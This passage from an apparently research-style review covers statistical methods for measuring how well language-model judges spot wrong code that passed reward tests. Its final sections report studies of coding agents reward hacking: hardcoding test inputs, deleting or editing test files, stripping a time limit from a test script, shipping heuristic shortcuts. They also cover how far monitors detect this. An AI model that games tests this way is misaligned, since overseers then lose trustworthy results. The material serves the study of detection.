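The seven-program example used earlier to explain the AUC also shows how both methods work. The three false passes had suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the four genuine passes had 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. DeLong's method first calculates a success rate for each program, counting ties as half. For a false pass, this is the share of genuine passes that score lower, which gives 1, 0.75 and 0.625. For a genuine pass, it is the share of false passes that score higher, which gives 1/3, 5/6, 1 and 1. Both lists average 0.79, which is the AUC.

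The variance of the AUC is the variance of the first list divided by three, plus the variance of the second list divided by four:

**0.0365 ÷ 3 + 0.0995 ÷ 4 = 0.037**

The standard error is the square root of this, 0.19, so the 95% interval runs from 0.41 to 1.17, even though an AUC can't exceed 1. The formula assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve, which is a poor assumption with seven programs.

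Obuchowski's method takes each program's deviation from the average and adds up the deviations within each task before squaring the totals. Suppose the false passes at 0.9 and 0.6 were written for one task, the false pass at 0.3 and the genuine pass at 0.7 for a second, and the other three genuine passes for a third. In the second task, the judge scored the wrong program too low and the right one too high. DeLong's method would treat these two errors as independent, while Obuchowski's adds them together. It also combines the three good results in the third task. The standard error is 0.29 with Obuchowski's method, up from 0.19 with DeLong's.

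With many tasks, Obuchowski's formula and the task-cluster bootstrap should give similar intervals. The formula is quicker and gives the same answer every time. The bootstrap works for almost any measure, including detection at a fixed false-alarm rate, and its percentile interval can't go above 1.

*Evaluation of Risk Prediction with Hierarchical Data* also describes a method by Rosner, Qiu and Lee, designed for data such as measurements of both eyes in one person. The method first transforms the scores so that they follow a normal distribution. This seems poorly suited to the coarse scores of language-model judges, because no transformation can separate programs with the same score.

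### Comparing two AUCs

Two judges who read the same programs share some of their luck. If the sample happens to include many easy bugs, both AUCs go up. The variance of the difference between them takes this into account:

**variance of A − B = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B**

To include the covariance between two judges' AUCs, the bootstrap has to draw one set of tasks, compute both AUCs on it, take the difference, and repeat. The percentiles of those differences give the interval. Zhang did this with DeepSeek's and MiMo's scores on the programs that DeepSeek wrote. MiMo's AUC was 0.025 lower, with an interval from −0.090 to +0.040, so this doesn't establish which judge was better. If MiMo's AUC was about as uncertain as DeepSeek's, drawing tasks separately for each judge would have given an interval about a third wider.

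When two pools of programs share tasks, drawing the tasks separately for each pool can change a conclusion. DeepSeek and MiMo each judged the programs DeepSeek wrote and the programs MiMo wrote. For each pool, Zhang subtracted the author's AUC from the other judge's, then added the two differences to get −0.073. Using the same draw of tasks for all four AUCs gave an interval from −0.134 to −0.013, which excludes zero. Drawing tasks separately for the two pools gave −0.162 to +0.016, which includes it. A set of tasks that suits DeepSeek raises its AUC on both pools, but that AUC is subtracted in one difference and added in the other, so the effects partly cancel in the sum. Drawing tasks separately loses this cancellation. Zhang draws no conclusion about the judges from the sum, because several explanations would fit it.

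*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting a standard error with each difference between models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that a well-controlled paired comparison can detect differences several times smaller than an unpaired one can.

A confidence interval on the difference between two judges' AUCs is a better test than the common shortcut of checking whether their separate intervals overlap, which is too strict. If two independent AUCs have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the AUCs are 3.92 standard errors apart, but a 95% interval on the difference excludes zero once they are 2.77 standard errors apart. The shortcut is usually even stricter by comparison when both judges score the same programs.

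For example, Claude's AUC in the programming contest was 0.622 (0.557 to 0.689) when it saw only the problem and the code, and 0.699 (0.633 to 0.763) when it also saw the participant's relevant conversations with AI tools. The intervals overlap considerably, but the paired difference was 0.076 (0.034 to 0.120), so the conversations very probably helped.

Amin and colleagues used paired differences to compare inputs but not judges. They describe Claude (AUC 0.699) and Gemini (0.769) as indistinguishable at ranking submissions because their intervals overlap. Judging by the widths of those intervals, a paired interval for the difference would exclude zero if the two judges' resampled AUCs had a correlation of about 0.26 or more, which is easily possible when both read the same 517 programs. It is safer to say that the published intervals don't settle whether Gemini was better, even before allowing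 for the small number of problems.

When each AUC comes from a different pool of programs, there are no shared rows to pair. A *two-sample* bootstrap draws tasks from each pool separately and subtracts the AUCs. Zhang used this to compare MiMo's AUC on its own false passes, 0.639 (0.590 to 0.690), with its AUC on a small model's false passes, 0.786 (0.710 to 0.860). An earlier version of the analysis included the claim that these intervals didn't overlap, but the gap between them shrank from 0.020 to about 0.007 with BCa intervals. Zhang retired the claim as "convention-sensitive" and instead reported the difference between the AUCs, −0.148 (−0.236 to −0.057).

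The gap between two interval ends was a bad measure of the evidence for a difference, because small changes in calculating the ends have a large effect on the gap. The evidence itself had not weakened. The two-sample interval may still be somewhat too wide, because both pools consist of solutions to MBPP exercises and may share some tasks, which could make their AUCs tend to rise and fall together.

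None of these intervals can be used to predict how a third judge would perform. Radiologists have studied the equivalent problem, in which several doctors read the same scans. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* describes a model by Obuchowski and Rockette that allows for correlation between readers' errors, since they all read the same cases, and treats the readers as a random sample of possible readers. A similar analysis of language models would need many more than two judges, and it would be hard to justify treating any set of commercial models as a random sample.

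### Comparisons within a task and between tasks

A *pooled AUC* covers all pairs of a false pass and a genuine pass. In some pairs the two programs solve the same task, and in others they solve different tasks. The pooled AUC is the average of the AUCs for these two groups, weighted by the number of pairs:

**pooled AUC = (within-task pairs × within-task AUC + between-task pairs × between-task AUC) ÷ all pairs**

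A judge can score well on pairs of programs from different tasks without detecting any bugs. Suppose there are 20 tasks with four accepted programs each. In each of four hard tasks, three programs are wrong and one is right. In the 16 easy tasks, all four are right. The judge gives every program for a hard task a suspicion score of 0.8 and every program for an easy task a score of 0.1, regardless of the code.

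The 12 false passes and 68 genuine passes form 816 pairs. In 768 of them, the genuine pass is for an easy task, and the judge ranks all of these pairs correctly. In the other 48, both programs are for hard tasks and their scores tie. Each tie counts as half a correct ranking, which adds 24. The pooled AUC is therefore 792 ÷ 816, or 0.97. Only 12 pairs compare programs for the same task, and the judge's AUC on those is 0.5.

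This judge could still be useful for finding tasks whose tests need repair, but it would be nearly useless for checking rewards. It would penalise the correct program for a hard task exactly as much as the three incorrect ones, so all four would still get identical advantages in GRPO.

When few tasks have both a false pass and a genuine pass, within-task performance barely affects the pooled AUC. Zhang's DeepSeek pool had only 18 such tasks. With four programs per task, each could contribute at most four within-task pairs, from two wrong programs and two right ones. At most 18 × 4 = 72 of the pool's 217 × 1,225 = 265,825 pairs were therefore within-task, or 0.03%. If the judge went from getting all of those pairs wrong to getting them all right, the pooled AUC would rise by less than 0.0003.

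MiMo's pool is only slightly better. It has 24 mixed tasks, so at most 96 of its 194,250 pairs are within a task. For both models, the pooled AUC is in practice a between-task AUC.

The judges may still have done more than recognise difficult tasks. A judge that finds a bug in one program and no fault in another will usually order them correctly whether or not they solve the same task. Accuracy on between-task pairs can therefore come from either finding bugs or recognising difficult tasks. Within-task pairs separate the two abilities, because anything that depends only on the task is the same for both programs.

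Eighteen tasks are too few for a precise within-task AUC. When Zhang compared the two judges' within-task AUCs on the DeepSeek pool, the interval on the difference was 0.36 wide, compared with 0.13 for the pooled AUCs. With so few tasks, each judge's within-task AUC is also weak evidence of how well it discriminates.

Sampling more programs per task would help up to a point. With 16 programs, a mixed task could have up to 64 within-task pairs, and more tasks would be mixed. But the extra pairs in an already mixed task would still come from the same task, so the number of mixed tasks matters more than the number of pairs.

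AUCs for individual tasks need even more caution. Amin and colleagues report that Gemini's AUC on one contest problem was 0.0614, so it ranked accepted programs below almost all the rejected ones, despite a pooled AUC of 0.77. One of the 13 problems had 115 attempts and a single accepted program, and 7 ÷ 114 is 0.0614. The result therefore probably comes from that problem and reflects Gemini's low score for one program. It is a reason to examine why Gemini scored that program so low, but not good evidence that Gemini generally ranks solutions to that problem backwards.

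### What the interval leaves out

Resampling tasks measures only the uncertainty from which tasks were sampled. It does not account for labelling errors, because the resamples contain the same wrong labels. If those errors lower a judge's measured AUC from 0.90 to 0.86, the confidence interval will centre on 0.86. More tasks will narrow the interval around 0.86 until it excludes the true value of 0.90.

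The judge's own inconsistency is harder to account for. Zhang had the judges reread some programs with the same prompt, for 600 repeat judgements in all. The temperature was 0, at which a model should always choose its most likely next token and so repeat its answer. The stated probabilities still changed, by a root-mean-square of between 0.156 and 0.322 depending on the judge and the pool. A value of 0.3 could arise if every probability moved by 0.3, or if 9% of the programs went from 0 to 1 or back and the rest stayed the same. Amin and colleagues also found that probabilities moved at temperature 0 among 17 pairs of consecutive submissions with identical code.

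The task-cluster bootstrap captures some of this. If the changes are random and independent across programs, they are already part of the scores and add to the variation between tasks that the bootstrap measures. But random changes also tend to pull the AUC towards 0.5, because they scramble the order of programs the judge would otherwise rank correctly, and the interval doesn't correct for that.

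Asking the judge several times and averaging its answers reduces the noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* separates two sources of noise, the choice of questions and the variation in a model's answers. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it puts the standard error of a paired comparison at about 4 percentage points with single answers and 1 to 2 points with averaged ones. Those figures are for models writing code, and the benefit for judges could be larger or smaller, depending on how much of their error is random.

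The interval does not account for changes that affect a whole run at once, such as the provider updating the model or the judge scoring every false pass a little more harshly that day. Zhang repeated the judgements for four combinations of judge and pool. In one of them, where MiMo judged its own programs, the shift was systematic enough that its interval excluded zero. Zhang therefore treated some of the other MiMo results as descriptive only. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a similar check, comparing two samples from the same model, where any apparent difference must be false.

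Zhang's third judge, GPT-5.6, read 2,680 programs in 35 batches during a single session. Earlier batches could have influenced how it judged later ones, and one session isn't enough to measure how much sessions differ. Zhang calls the resulting intervals "session-conditional", meaning they show how the AUC might vary with other tasks if everything about the session stayed the same.

The choice of benchmark is also fixed. Resampling MBPP tasks shows how a judge might do on similar short Python exercises, but not how it would do on a 500-line change to a web framework. Drawing more resamples wouldn't widen the interval to account for that difference.

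## What blind reading found on weak and strong models' errors

In Zhang's experiments, three large models judged programs without running them. They separated false passes from genuine passes well when small models wrote the programs, but did much worse when large models wrote them. The table gives each judge's pooled AUC on each item pool, with the AUC of code length alone for comparison.

| Judge | Small models' programs | DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programs | MiMo-v2.5-Pro's programs |
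|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.959 | 0.756 | 0.744 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.894 | 0.617 | 0.591 |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 0.786 | 0.592 | 0.639 |
| Code length | 0.672 and 0.634 | 0.655 | 0.674 |

The first column isn't directly comparable with the other two because the audit confirmed that the small models' false passes were wrong code, while the large models' false passes are programs that passed the reward tests and failed the extra ones.

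### Small models' errors

The first experiment tested whether a more capable model could tell apart programs that had earned the same reward. Deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B wrote the audited false passes. GPT-5.6 had an AUC of 0.959 on deepseek-coder-1.3b's programs and 0.958 on Llama-3.2-1B's, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 0.902 and 0.885, respectively.

Code length alone had AUCs of 0.672 and 0.634 on the same two sets. In both families, the false passes were typically 24 to 29 tokens longer than the genuine passes. The judges' intervals were entirely above those for code length, so the judges must have used more than length. In a later experiment, MiMo judged small models' programs with an AUC of 0.786 (0.710 to 0.860).

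Zhang briefly describes the sample as 400 programs split into several parts for reading in fresh sessions. The paper doesn't give the number of false passes, though this matters little for AUC. It also doesn't explain how the genuine passes were chosen, which could matter more. If they came mostly from easy tasks, the judges could tell them apart from the false passes more easily.

Another problem with GPT-5.6's score is that the model had reviewed the project's code repository on 10 July for an unrelated purpose. Zhang disclosed this before the judging began and removed the six tasks that GPT-5.6 had demonstrably looked at, but the model may have retained information about the others.

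The other problem is that GPT-5.6 may have been able to run the programs it was judging. It worked inside Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding client, with a setting that let it delegate parts of a job to sub-tasks. Zhang describes the reading as execution-free, but the paper doesn't explain what stopped GPT-5.6 from running code. Zhang used the session records of a later experiment to confirm the model and its reasoning setting, but doesn't mention searching them for commands. Rerunning the reward tests wouldn't have helped GPT-5.6, because every program passes them, but trying a few new inputs could have exposed many of the bugs.

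DeepSeek's pooled AUC of 0.894 (0.847 to 0.936) is therefore the safer figure. Zhang called DeepSeek through an API, and it had no earlier exposure to the repository. Its score is good evidence that a large model can rank small models' wrong programs below their correct ones just by reading them.

The pooled AUC is weaker evidence that DeepSeek found the specific bug in each program, because Zhang reports no within-task AUC for this pool. False passes are heavily concentrated in certain tasks. When the Qwen model trained on the weak tests, they made up 45.9% of rewarded programs on tasks an earlier check had flagged for leaky tests, and 2.1% on the clean ones. The other two families showed similarly large gaps. A judge could therefore reach a high pooled AUC partly by recognising which tasks small models tend to get wrong.

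### Large models' own errors

DeepSeek and MiMo then judged their own programs, four per task. Of DeepSeek's programs, 95.4% had passed the reward tests, compared with 85.0% of MiMo's. MiMo's output limit was 4,096 tokens instead of 2,048 because its hidden reasoning counts towards the limit. At the lower limit, 13 of its 40 trial answers were empty.

DeepSeek's AUC on its own programs was 0.617 (0.555 to 0.679) and MiMo's was 0.639 (0.590 to 0.690). Both did better than guessing, but neither did better than predicting errors from code length. Both AUCs were lower than on the small models' programs, by 0.276 (0.200 to 0.352) for DeepSeek and 0.148 for MiMo.

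The judges were also reading code from much stronger authors, so these drops don't show that a model is worse at judging its own work. To separate the two effects, Zhang had DeepSeek and MiMo judge each other's programs. The other model did slightly worse than the author on both pools, by 0.025 on DeepSeek's programs (0.090 worse to 0.040 better) and by 0.048 on MiMo's (0.109 worse to 0.012 better). It should have done better if self-judging were the problem.

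Zhang preregistered the comparison on DeepSeek's programs and classed the result as unresolved. Both intervals include zero, and a difference in ability could hide a self-judging penalty. MiMo was the weaker judge on the small models' programs. If it is weaker in general, DeepSeek should have clearly beaten it on DeepSeek's programs, and a self-judging penalty might explain why DeepSeek's lead was so small. But a large penalty is hard to reconcile with the results on MiMo's programs, where MiMo did slightly better despite apparently being the weaker judge.

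### Telling a judge whose code it is

Zhang also tested whether explicit claims about who wrote a program change a judge's ratings. In the prompt, Zhang told the judge either that it had written the program or that another model had, whether or not this was true.

Telling DeepSeek that it had written the code lowered the probability of correctness it gave false passes, relative to genuine passes, by 4.3 percentage points on its own programs (interval from 8.9 lower to 0.1 higher). On MiMo's programs, where the claim was false, it raised this relative probability by 6.3 points (1.3 to 11.8). These shifts differed by 10.6 points (3.5 to 17.8), a difference that remained significant after correcting for testing two judges. With MiMo as the judge, the equivalent difference was 2.1 points in the opposite direction, and its interval included zero.

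DeepSeek may have responded to whether the claim about authorship was true, perhaps because the style of its own code was familiar. Alternatively, claims about authorship may affect ratings of some kinds of false pass more than others, and the two pools may contain different kinds. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Neither judge went easier on its own false passes when told that they were its own. This doesn't rule out other forms of self-favouring. Zhang cites a study in which monitors were more lenient towards actions when the layout of the conversation presented the actions as theirs, but not when they were simply told so.

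### A stronger judge

GPT-5.6 read the pools of both large models, DeepSeek and MiMo, in a single session, again without the six tasks it had seen before. Excluding those tasks removed 47 genuine passes and no false passes. GPT-5.6's AUC was 0.756 (0.698 to 0.812) on DeepSeek's programs and 0.744 (0.687 to 0.803) on MiMo's. When DeepSeek and MiMo judged their own programs, their AUCs were lower than GPT-5.6's by 0.136 and 0.104, respectively. Using code length alone gave AUCs that were lower than GPT-5.6's by 0.10 and 0.07.

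GPT-5.6 may therefore be a better judge than the other two, but its scores are still about 0.2 below the 0.959 it had on the small models' programs. Zhang treats these scores as descriptive only. Earlier exposure to the repository probably raised them, and effects that built up during a long session may have raised them too.

The order of the programs may also have raised these scores. All the false passes were in the first 18 of the 35 batches, so the last 17 contained only genuine passes. If GPT-5.6 became more lenient as the session went on, the later genuine passes would get lower suspicion scores and the pooled AUC would rise, even if the model's ability to find bugs stayed the same.

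The average AUC within the first 18 batches was lower than the pooled figure, at 0.695 for DeepSeek's programs and 0.621 for MiMo's. Part of the pooled AUC therefore seems to come from differences between batches. Either leniency or easier tasks in the later batches could explain this. Shuffling the programs would have largely avoided the problem.

### Finding bugs or recognising tasks

For 184 of DeepSeek's 217 false passes (84.8%) and 136 of MiMo's 175 (77.7%), the pool has no genuine pass for the same task. The pooled AUC can only compare these programs with solutions to other tasks, so recognising a difficult task helps a judge as much as finding a bug.

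In both pools, a task's share of false passes also correlated with how often its tests had passed a small model's incorrect code (rank correlations of 0.605 and 0.631). The large models thus tended to fail the extra tests on the same tasks as the small one, and a judge could benefit from recognising those tasks. Zhang considers this the simplest explanation for the judges' remaining success.

Within-task AUCs remove this cue, but they rest on only 18 of DeepSeek's tasks and 24 of MiMo's.

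| Judge | Within-task AUC, DeepSeek's programs | Within-task AUC, MiMo's programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.775 | 0.635 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.685 | 0.559 |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 0.574 | 0.431 |

MiMo's AUC on its own programs was 0.639 overall but 0.431 within tasks, which is below chance. It gave false passes higher suspicion scores than most of the pool, but not higher than correct solutions to the same tasks. This pattern fits task recognition well, though with so few programs it could easily be due to chance.

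Zhang concludes that these results don't support any claim about detecting individual errors, because DeepSeek's and MiMo's within-task AUCs didn't differ clearly. DeepSeek's AUC was 0.111 higher on DeepSeek's programs (interval from 0.074 lower to 0.287 higher) and 0.128 higher on MiMo's (0.080 lower to 0.333 higher).

The conclusion seems right, but these intervals support it only indirectly, because they compare the judges with each other and not with guessing. A better reason is that only 33 of DeepSeek's false passes and 39 of MiMo's have a correct solution to the same task for comparison. If the two judges' errors were independent, the published intervals would imply a margin of roughly 0.13 to 0.15 on either side of each AUC. The margin would be wider if the judges tended to misjudge the same programs.

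DeepSeek's 0.685 on its own programs might therefore be better than guessing, and GPT-5.6's 0.775 quite possibly is. The three judges also rank in the same order on both pools and on the small models' programs. We would expect this if some of them can find bugs, but anyone building a reward system needs to know how often they do, and 18 tasks are too few to measure that.

### Unaudited labels

The paper describes no audit of the large models' false passes. In the Qwen audit, only 47.57% of the recorded false passes were wrong code. The existing audit rules wouldn't cover the new pools either, because the rules came from the 250 training tasks and the large models also solved the other 128.

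Mislabelled programs could account for much of the drop. As an illustration, suppose that DeepSeek's true AUC was still 0.894 on its own programs, that only 47.57% of the false passes were really wrong, and that all the genuine passes were right. By the label-error formula, the observed AUC would be

**0.5 + 0.4757 × (0.894 − 0.5) = 0.69**

About 70% of the false passes would have to be mislabelled to produce the observed figure of 0.617. For MiMo, the same calculation predicts 0.64, almost exactly what Zhang observed.

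For each judge, the table shows how many false passes would have to be correct programs for labelling errors to explain the entire drop. These figures are calculated from the published AUCs, not measured by checking the labels.

| Judge | DeepSeek's false passes | MiMo's false passes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 44% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70% | 77% |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 68% | 51% |

A pool has only one true share of mislabelled programs, so if labelling errors alone explained the results, the three judges' implied shares should agree within each column. They don't agree well, although the uncertainty is large. Considering only the intervals around the AUCs on DeepSeek's programs, DeepSeek's result implies that 55% to 86% of the false passes are mislabelled, and GPT-5.6's implies 32% to 57%. These ranges barely overlap, so labelling errors alone are a possible but strained explanation.

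The formula also assumes that judges score mislabelled programs like other correct ones. If judges rate them as less likely to be correct, the true share of mislabelled programs could be higher than the table suggests.

There are two reasons to expect more labelling errors in the large models' pools than in the small models'. On Mbpp/806, the reference solution is wrong, so every fully correct program fails the extra tests. A model that reliably solves this task has all four of its programs mislabelled, while a weak model that often fails the reward tests has fewer. Stronger models should also write fewer real bugs, so faulty tests would cause a larger share of their recorded false passes.

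The overall rates fit this explanation. Among programs that passed the reward tests, 15.0% of DeepSeek's and 13.6% of MiMo's failed the extra tests, compared with 15.3% for the small 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model before training. It would be surprising if the much larger models really wrote hidden bugs in short exercises about as often as Qwen. The comparison isn't exact, because Qwen's passing programs probably come from easier tasks.

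When a large model had any false pass on a task, usually all of its programs that passed the reward tests failed the extra tests. This happened on 47 of 65 such tasks for DeepSeek and 42 of 66 for MiMo. Either a faulty test or a consistent misreading of the task would have this effect. Before any training, the three small-model families gave the same wrong outputs on a minority of the tasks they all got wrong, so a shared misreading is possible.

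Auditing these labels would be the most useful next step. The two pools contain 392 false passes, about a seventh of the number in the Qwen audit, and the judges' existing scores could be reused.

### Subtler errors, harder tasks and different procedures

Stronger models may also make mistakes that are harder to detect. The best independent evidence for this comes from outside programming. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and language reasoning, then had each model judge all 15 models' answers. Each judge had no reference answer and reasoned at length before giving a yes-or-no verdict.

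Zhou and colleagues compared how well the judges caught wrong answers, using only questions that every model had answered wrongly at least once. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The pattern was similar in all three subjects and for nearly all the judges. It also held for reasoning models, for a judge with 235 billion parameters and with different prompts.

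Zhou and colleagues examined individual cases and found that weak models often contradicted themselves, which gave the judge an easy reason to reject the answer. Stronger models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. Another language model checked the answers for surface-level errors and found fewer in those from stronger models.

Greater leniency could explain part of the fall in detection, because the judges also accepted correct answers from the stronger models slightly more often. But detection fell steeply, so the judges became worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

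Wrong labels could be a problem here too. Even the best models would appear to fail a question with a wrong answer key, so such questions are especially likely to be among those Zhou and colleagues selected. They used a second check by a language model to stop the grading software from rejecting correct answers, but this wouldn't necessarily catch a wrong key.

MiMo's verdicts on code changed in a similar way. It flagged 54.5% of the false passes and 10.5% of the genuine passes among the small models' programs, but 9.7% and 3.3% among its own. This result fits both explanations, because labelling errors could cause much of the fall in detection. A judge that accepts a correct program mislabelled as incorrect appears to have missed a bug.

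Task difficulty seems less likely to explain the drop, at least if it means that the judge can't solve the task. Zhou and colleagues found that difficulty mainly affected whether judges accepted correct answers and had no consistent effect on whether they caught wrong ones. Judges in that study rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of questions and 0.6% in the easiest, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of research on faulty reward checkers.

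This is probably because the judges worked out their own answers and compared them with the ones they were given. Their own answers were more often wrong on hard questions. Zhou and colleagues examined cases where a judge had rejected a correct answer to a hard question, and found such a mistake in 39.1% of them. We would therefore expect more false alarms if the large models' pools were simply too hard for the judges, but MiMo raised fewer.

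Task difficulty could still matter as a cue. A small model's program for a hard task is quite likely to be wrong, so a judge can do well by distrusting programs for hard tasks. Large models solve many of those tasks, which makes the cue less useful and lowers the pooled AUC, even if the judge is just as good at finding bugs.

Differences in procedure matter most for GPT-5.6, which read the small models' programs in fresh sessions and the large models' programs in one long session. They less obviously explain why the scores of DeepSeek and MiMo also fell, since Zhang called both through APIs. We don't know how Zhang chose the genuine passes for the 400-program sample, so we can't tell how much the choice of programs affected the first set of scores.

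Labelling errors probably explain a substantial part of the drop, and subtler errors may well explain much of the rest, but the data aren't enough to separate the two effects. An audit could leave DeepSeek's AUC near 0.62 or raise it above 0.8, and the two results would have very different implications for using such a judge on code from large models.

### Other evidence on strong authors and self-judging

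Results on Jiang and colleagues' benchmark of paired programs were similar. Judges were less accurate on Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions than on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but Gemini's solutions may also have been for harder problems.

*Humanity's Last Code Exam* had twelve models judge their own solutions and checked the solutions with official contest tests, which are probably more reliable than automatically generated ones. The three models best at programming had AUCs of 0.63 (o4-mini), 0.72 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 0.66 (o3-mini). DeepSeek-R1 had an AUC of 0.81, though it solved only about a third as many problems as o4-mini.

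Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between how well a model solves problems and how well it judges its own solutions is about −0.27, which chance could easily produce with so few models. The lowest AUC, GPT-4o-mini's 0.60, rests on only about seven correct solutions if the test used every attempt. The benchmark therefore gives no sign that models that solve more problems are better judges of their own code, but it doesn't establish that they are worse. A stronger model may be a better judge but also make errors that are harder to find, and self-judging results reflect both effects.

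The small models' own confidence was almost no use for finding their false passes. For the two families whose programs the judges had read, Zhang measured the probability each model assigned to the text of its own programs. Among programs of similar length, this separated false passes from genuine passes with an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.54. Zhang ran this analysis after seeing the data, and matching on length discarded about four-fifths of the records. Measuring this probability also differs from asking the model to read a program and judge it. But together with DeepSeek's 0.894, the result suggests that a model's confidence in its own program may not reveal errors that a larger model can detect by reading it.

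Gupta and Joshi's survey covers 58 studies published up to September 2026. It discusses Zhang's training and audit results but doesn't describe a replication of the judge experiments. The survey concentrates on how checker errors affect training, so it may have left out a replication.

A replication would be cheap, since each of the two self-judging studies cost about 20 yuan or less, including generating the programs. Ideally, it would use stronger models to write the programs, because according to Zhang, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro ranked only about 16th and 17th on a coding index in July 2026. More programs per task and a wider range of tasks would also help.

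## Detecting cheating is a different test from detecting mistakes

The false passes in Zhang's experiments look like mistakes rather than cheating. Zhang searched them for signs of cheating in all three small-model families and found none. In the largest persistent group of errors, the 55 confirmed wrong programs were all different, so the model wasn't repeating one trick that passed the tests. The judges' AUCs on mistakes of this kind ranged from 0.59 to 0.96.

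Other studies test judges on solutions that game the scoring, usually called *reward hacking*. For example, a program might recognise the inputs of known tests and return stored answers, or a model might change the tests. Judges have sometimes done very well at spotting this, but it can be much easier than finding an accidental bug.

In the second-largest-number task, a program could cheat by checking whether its input is one of the three test lists, `[1, 2, 3]`, `[10, 4, 7]` or `[5, 9]`, and returning 2, 7 or 5. A judge can flag this program without working out the right answer for any list, because a genuine solution would not need to list those inputs. The buggy program `sorted(xs)[-2]` has no such hardcoded inputs, so the judge has to find the bug to reject it.

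### Contest problems that agents could game

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents (language models that can edit files and run commands) 154 hard contest problems and made it easy to cheat. Each agent worked in a folder containing the problem, a solution template, most of the tests and the script that ran them, and could read or change any of these files. Gabor and colleagues held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

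They compared three ways of detecting cheating:

- a check for edits to the test files
- the held-out tests, which flagged any solution that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one
- a language-model judge, which saw only the problem and the final program and classified the program as cheating, a heuristic shortcut or a legitimate attempt

A human reviewer then examined the flagged cases.

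In nine of the problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the task. Most judges did very well on the other 145. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors on the programs from two of the agents, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, missed four cheats.

These results rest on only 12 cheats, and going by the published breakdown, only about four of them were on the 145 unambiguous problems. Even if a judge catches all four, the 95% interval for its miss rate runs from 0% to 60%. Apart from some spot checks, the reviewers looked only at programs that a detector had flagged, so a cheat that every detector missed would have counted as honest.

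The held-out tests were worse at separating cheating from honest failure. Across all three agents, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. The reviewers classed seven of these as cheating and three as heuristic shortcuts. The other four were honest failures. Three programs were too slow, and one missed an edge case.

GPT-5 correctly classified honest failures like these as legitimate attempts. But they are also false passes, so a judge of correctness should reject them, at least if slow programs count as wrong. A judge can therefore get a perfect score for detecting cheating while accepting wrong code.

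The check for file edits found misbehaviour that a judge reading only the program couldn't see, but it didn't expose any wrong code. Gemini CLI was the only agent to touch the test files. It deleted them five times after passing the tests, and once it changed the testing script before its final test run. That change removed a time limit, so Gabor and colleagues counted it as cheating, but the final program was correct even under the original script.

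Some solutions fall between cheating and honest failure. On the unambiguous problems, 20.7% of the solutions from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were heuristic shortcuts. One solved small inputs properly but printed 0 for all large ones, with a comment that most large test cases "likely have answer 0". The comment makes the shortcut easy to spot, but without it a judge would have to work out whether 0 was a reasonable answer. Three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed every test, including the held-out ones.

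Sometimes the program alone doesn't show whether its author cheated. GPT-5 missed two cheats on the ambiguous problems, and in both cases the agent had written code to match an incorrect test. The judge couldn't see the tests, so the code may have looked like an ordinary mistake. A judge checking only for correctness could reject such a program without knowing why it was wrong.

Cheating is also harder to detect in larger projects. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered tests to contradict the task description, so any solution that passed must have violated the description. Language-model monitors detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems, but only 42% to 65% on issues from larger software projects. Gabor and colleagues point out that in many of the *ImpossibleBench* cheats, the agent corrected a wrong test. The agents had been told not to change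 the tests, but without that instruction the corrections would arguably have been helpful.

### A drop on hidden tests doesn't prove cheating

A solution can do well on visible tests and worse on hidden ones because of cheating or an ordinary failure to generalise. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) found both in machine-learning tasks. It gave agents data with a planted shortcut that raised the public score but didn't help on hidden data, and used language-model judges to decide which runs had cheated.

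About 70% of the runs judged honest also did worse on the hidden data, so the size of the drop was more informative than whether there was one. In the task scored by accuracy, the median drop was 25 percentage points for runs judged to be cheating and 0.5 points for the others. This difference doesn't independently confirm the judges' decisions, because they had seen the hidden scores before making them.

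Even so, some benchmark developers count the entire difference between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking. *Hacking or Just Failing?* gives the example of SpecBench, whose developers do this while reporting that deliberate exploits are rare.

### Reading whole sessions

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, had judges read entire coding sessions instead of single programs. Their benchmark, TRACE, contains 517 *trajectories*, which are records of a user and a coding agent working together, averaging about 26 turns. In 268 of them, the agent cheats in one or more of 54 ways, from changing tests to manipulating measures of code style. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the trajectories, and three software engineers reviewed them and accepted about 81%.

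The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read one trajectory at a time and 63% when it compared several. These scores are macro-averaged F1, the mean of the F1 for cheating trajectories and the F1 for benign ones. The paper calls this measure the "Detection Rate", but it is not the share of cheats detected.

On a set with TRACE's mix of trajectories, tossing a coin for each one would score about 50%. A judge that raised no false alarms would score 45% if it caught about one cheat in eight, and 63% if it caught about a third. When judging single trajectories, Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms but missed most of the cheats. The low scores for single trajectories may therefore partly reflect leniency rather than poor discrimination.

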